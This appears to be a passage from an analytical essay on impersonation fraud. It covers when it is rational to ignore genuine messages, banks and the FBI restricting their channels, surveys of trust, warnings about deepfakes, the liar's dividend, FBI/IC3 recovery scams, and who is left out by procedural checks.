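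Akerlof listed brand names, guarantees and licences among the things that keep markets working when buyers cannot judge quality themselves. Impersonation also damages these remedies, because a fraudster posing as a bank or an attorney copies them.

### When it pays to ignore a genuine message

Let p be the chance that a message is genuine, B the benefit of acting on it if it is, and L the loss from acting on it if it's fake. Ignoring it gains and loses nothing. Acting on it is better on average when

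p × B − (1 − p) × L > 0

which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L)

If a routine notice is worth $20 to a customer and acting on a fake would cost $2,000, the customer benefits on average from acting on every message only if more than about 99% (2,000/2,020) are genuine. In a channel that is 95% genuine, the customer would gain an average of $19 per message from real notices and lose $100 to fakes. Ignoring the channel is therefore rational, even though most of the rejected messages are genuine.

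| Illustrative message | Benefit if genuine (B) | Loss if fake (L) | Act only if the chance it is genuine exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine notice from a bank | $20 | $2,000 | 99% |
| The same notice, if the bank refunds 90% of the loss | $20 | $200 | 91% |
| Alert about a theft in progress | $2,000 | $2,000 | 50% |
| Offer to recover $100,000 for a 15% fee | $85,000 | $15,000 | 15% |

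Refunds make the 95% channel usable again, but the fakes are no easier to recognise, someone else bears the loss, and customers may take less care. The threshold for responding to a theft alert is low because customers have good reason to respond even when they have doubts, which helps to explain why fraudsters imitate these alerts so often.

Recipients have a third choice, which is to check first, for example by calling back on a known number. If checking costs c and is always accurate, its average value is p × B − c, so it beats ignoring the message when p > c/B. If the recipient's time is worth $40 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1.33 and is worthwhile for the $20 notice whenever the chance that it's genuine exceeds about 7%. A half-hour wait in a phone queue costs $20, so it is never worthwhile for that notice. A bank that is slow to answer its phone therefore gives customers a reason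 to ignore its genuine messages.

### Institutions that give up channels

In June 2026, after a rise in fake texts about suspicious or declined transactions, Bank of Ireland's *Fraud alert* (2026) told customers never to rely on phone numbers or links in messages. This advice is sensible, but it also applies to the bank's genuine texts, which can now do little more than prompt customers to look up the bank's number.

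In January 2022, after a wave of fake texts in the name of the bank OCBC, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the banks' trade association announced that banks in Singapore would remove clickable links from texts and emails to retail customers.

The FBI says its complaint centre, IC3, has no social media presence and never contacts people directly by phone, email, social media, app, online chat or public forum. If investigators need more information, staff from a local FBI office or other law enforcement officers get in touch. A call claiming to be from IC3 is therefore always fake, but one claiming to be from an FBI field office might be real, and the person who answers has to know the difference.

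Some genuine notices look so much like fakes that even the sender confuses the two. When the US credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed a huge data breach in 2017, it put its advice for victims on a new site, equifaxsecurity2017.com, outside its usual domain. A software developer registered a domain with the same words in a different order to show how easy the site was to imitate, and Equifax's own Twitter account then sent several people to the imitation.

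An industry speaker quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Why Fraud in Bank Communications Has Been So Hard to Shake* describes customers who call their bank about a suspicious message, learn that it's real, conclude that they can't tell real messages from fake ones, and start to believe everything. The article adds that customers lose trust in the bank and ignore its real fraud alerts. Different customers may react differently, but the article gives no measurements of either reaction.

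### What surveys of trust measure

Surveys give very different impressions of how much trust institutions have lost, and the results tend to suit whoever commissioned them.

| Place | Commissioned by | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | American Bankers Association | 86% say their bank takes proactive steps to protect them |
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong Association of Banks | Nearly all respondents are confident in data security |
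| UK and United States | iProov, which sells identity checks | 48% doubt "almost everything" they see online because of AI |
| UK | Digidentity, which sells identity checks | 69% doubt their bank's ability to detect deepfakes |

The American figures come from the ABA Banking Journal (2026), which also reports that 54% of consumers had received a fraud alert from their bank and that 96% of them found the alerts valuable. This is the best evidence that customers are still listening. The same survey in October 2025, reported by the ABA Banking Journal (2025), gave almost identical results, with 87% crediting their bank with proactive steps and 96% valuing the alerts. The results show no collapse in trust over the five months between the surveys.

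But someone who mistook a genuine alert for a scam and deleted it might well say in the survey that they had never received one. The 96% may therefore leave out people who rejected a real alert.

The Asset's *Digital banking secures high public trust* (2025) reports on a Hong Kong survey that asked individuals and small firms about digital banking. Confidence that a bank keeps data safe is different from confidence that a message really comes from the bank. Both kinds of confidence can easily coexist with fear of fraud, as they seem to in Vietnam. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese consumers trust digital banking but remain wary of online scams* (2026) reports that a regional survey found Vietnam had the highest trust in digital banking in Southeast Asia, along with widespread concern about online fraud and data breaches.

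*AI deepfakes trigger 'Great Trust Recession' online* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the results of iProov's survey of 2,000 people under the company's own slogan. People who say they doubt almost everything online presumably still open their bank's app, so their answers describe a mood better than they predict behaviour. The British figure, from SC Media UK's *British banking customers express concerns over AI deepfake security*, concerns the bank's ability to recognise fake customers and shows little about whether customers believe the bank's own messages.

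In KPMG's (2026) survey of 48 banks in 16 countries, 60% had seen an increase in complaints related to scams. Customers most often complained about refund decisions, obstacles to making payments, and a feeling that the bank could do more to protect them. They seem to want both more protection and fewer checks. KPMG also found that deepfakes and generative AI were not yet common in the banks' scam cases, so AI can't be the main cause of these complaints.

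None of these surveys measures how often people reject genuine messages. To measure that, a bank would have to send customers both genuine messages and harmless test fakes and record how they responded to each. Staff phishing drills usually count only the fakes that people click on, so an employee who ignores all email gets a perfect score.

### Do warnings help people tell the difference?

A warning can help people distinguish real messages from fake ones, or it can just make them more suspicious of both. Suppose people accept 80% of genuine messages and 40% of fakes. After a warning, they accept 40% of genuine messages and 20% of fakes. Fraudsters now deceive half as many people, but real institutions also have half as many of their messages accepted. People are no better at telling the two kinds of message apart, because they are still only twice as likely to accept a genuine message as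 a fake one.

*Who Falls for Phish?* (Sheng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2010) tested anti-phishing training on 1,001 people in an online role-play exercise. The training reduced people's tendency to enter information on phishing pages by 40%, though some of the materials also made them slightly less likely to click on legitimate links. This is a good result overall because the drop for fakes was much larger. The training taught people to check things such as web addresses, which still help to expose a copy, but the fakes in the study predate generative AI.

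*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes two survey experiments in which people who had read a warning about deepfakes were no better at spotting manipulated political videos. They were more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real. The experiments didn't involve banks or police forces, but a general warning about fake videos of officials could plausibly have the same effect.

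The effect of a warning may depend on whether it gives people something useful to check. The Boston Police Department's *FBI Issues Warning for Ongoing Scam Using Fake Messages from US Officials* tells people not to assume that a message from a senior US official is authentic. By itself, that advice can only raise suspicion. The FBI's statement that IC3 never asks for payment to recover money is more useful, because a fraudster posing as IC3 can't easily avoid asking for payment.

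An FBI alert from July 2026 recommends looking for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and unnatural movements, and listening to a caller's tone and word choice. But it also says that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify and that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Looking for flaws could do harm if people conclude that a video without visible flaws is genuine.

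More suspicion can still be worthwhile, even if it makes people ignore genuine messages along with fake ones. If a fake would cost someone 100 times as much as a genuine message is worth, they are better off ignoring half of each. But this suspicion does more harm than good when it applies to messages such as medical appointments or real fraud alerts.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

When people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught by a real one can more plausibly claim it is fake. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019).

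Companies have tried to use the existence of deepfakes to cast doubt on real recordings. In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued in 2023 that recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about the company's driver-assistance software might be deepfakes. The judge was unconvinced and wrote in a tentative ruling that accepting the argument would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility for it.

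The best experimental evidence concerns politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When politicians dismissed a true story about a scandal as misinformation, their support rose if the evidence was written, but hardly at all if it was a video. The results might not carry over to institutions, because customers may be less forgiving of a bank than voters are of a politician they already like. Viewers may also find video less convincing now than when the experiments took place.

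Signing official media could make it easier for institutions to deny real recordings. If a bank signed all its official videos, a leaked recording of one of its managers would not have the signature. The bank could cite that as a reason to doubt the recording, even though the signature was only meant to cover what the bank chose to publish.

Customers are in a weaker position than courts. Someone who recorded a bank employee giving bad advice may have only that recording, while the bank has its own call records and can decide whether to search them. Fraudsters also benefit, because they can tell a victim that a genuine warning from the bank is a scam.

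### Recovery scams and the FBI's impostors

People who have lost money to fraud need to hear from the authorities and often expect to. In April 2025 the FBI (2025) warned that it had received more than 100 reports of people posing as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) between December 2023 and February 2025. In one version, fraudsters joined online groups for fraud victims and posed as fellow victims under female names. They recommended contacting "Jaime Quin", supposedly IC3's "Chief Director", who claimed to have recovered the lost money and then tried to get access to the victim's financial information.

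The July 2026 alert describes two newer versions. In one, a victim who begins to suspect fraud threatens to report the scammers to the FBI. The scammers use this as a pretext for further contact, and someone posing as an FBI agent later messages the victim on Facebook Messenger with a link for updating the report.

The other version uses AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader urging people to file complaints on a fake IC3 site. The site resembles the real one, but every link outside the complaint form leads back to the home page. The form asks for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. People who submit it receive a reference number and are told that someone will be in touch. Like the form on contactftc.com, it gives fraudsters a list of people to defraud again.

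Even a warning about impostors can make a fake site seem genuine. BleepingComputer, a security news site, found a fake IC3 site that displayed the real site's notice about people impersonating IC3 staff (its report appears in mesazona's *FBI warns of cybercriminals using fake FBI crime reporting portals*, 2025). A visitor might reasonably think that only the real IC3 would post such a notice.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* (2026) repeats that total but omits the FBI's footnote that it may include losses from the earlier scam. The recovery scammers themselves may have taken only a small part of the $1.4 billion. The average loss is about $133,000 per complaint, close to the $117,000 average for cryptocurrency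 investment fraud, as would be expected if victims typically reported what they had lost in the first fraud plus a recovery fee.

The decision rule helps explain why these scams work on careful people. For an offer to recover $100,000 in return for a 15% fee, the rule favors paying if the chance that the offer is genuine is above 15%, so a victim who thinks the offer is probably fake might still pay. The rule's weakness is that the fraudster chooses the size of the promised benefit. A sensible victim would lower their estimate of that chance as the promise grew, but that is hard for someone who has just lost their savings.

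Genuine investigators have to approach fraud victims with a story similar to the one impersonators use. Through a programme called Operation Level Up, the FBI notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them didn't know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. These victims heard from a stranger who claimed to be from the FBI, knew about their investments and said their money was in danger, which is also how a recovery scam might begin. If victims dismiss the real contact, they may keep paying the fraudsters.

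Someone who files a complaint with a fake version of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), or who doesn't trust the real one, may lose the chance to get their money back. The FBI stresses that victims have to act quickly. In 2025, IC3 asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and stopped 58% of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take.

### Does trust move to procedures?

On a more optimistic view, people are losing trust only in cues that were never very reliable, and are learning to rely on proofs of identity and fixed procedures instead. A customer who confirms a call in the bank's app is better protected than one who relies on the caller's voice, and trusts the bank just as much.

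Regulators are encouraging this change. *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025), a circular from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, gives banks guidance under four headings: "Authenticate In-App", "Bye to unused functions", "Cancel suspicious payments" and "Deepfake detection". The first three measures do not require anyone to recognise a fake voice or face.

Procedures between institutions can work very well. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to fraudsters. The FBI had already asked the receiving bank to freeze the same account over a fraud in March, so that bank contacted the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions. The instructions turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the money without anyone at either bank having to judge whether the original email looked genuine.

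Ordinary customers have less time and fewer contacts. In the Digidentity survey, 62% said they would accept at most two extra minutes of security checks. That is enough time for a notification in an app but not for a long phone queue. By the earlier calculation, a two-minute check is worthwhile for almost any message.

Procedures also work only if people learn them from a reliable source. A fraudster can invent a procedure, with a reference number or a call from a "second department", and someone who has never seen the real one can't compare the two. The FBI (2025) advises people to type IC3's address into the browser and to avoid sponsored search results. This works only for people who already know the right address or have seen the advice on a genuine page.

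The optimistic view still seems broadly right for people who have an account, a bank card and the bank's app, because they can easily replace a weak cue with a strong check.

### Who is left out

People without a smartphone can't confirm a call in an app. People with poor eyesight, limited English or an unreliable connection may be able to, but only slowly or with help. Both groups have a higher c in the decision rule, so they more often have to choose between ignoring a message and acting on it unchecked. A bank text that other customers can easily verify can therefore be practically useless to them.

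People aged 60 and over made 29% of the recovery-scam complaints for which the FBI recorded an age, but reported 48% of the losses, an average of about $214,000 per complaint. The FBI offers this age group a telephone hotline for help with filing a complaint. A staffed phone line costs more to run than a web form, but it is probably better for someone who can't tell whether the form is real.

People of any age who are dealing with an institution for the first time are also at a disadvantage, because they have no trusted number to call and often have to find one in a crisis.

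Small and little-known institutions lose out too. *FBI renews warning on AI-generated deepfakes impersonating law enforcement* (2026), by the American law firm McDonald Hopkins, says that the July alert has implications for companies in fraud recovery, financial services and cybersecurity. An honest lawyer who helps fraud victims looks much like a fake one to a stranger, and may also charge a fee in advance. A victim is safest rejecting every unexpected offer of help, including the honest lawyer's. Akerlof's point about honest sellers applies most directly to small institutions, because a famous bank can build an app and teach millions of customers to use it, while a two-person law firm depends on clients looking it up in the state register.
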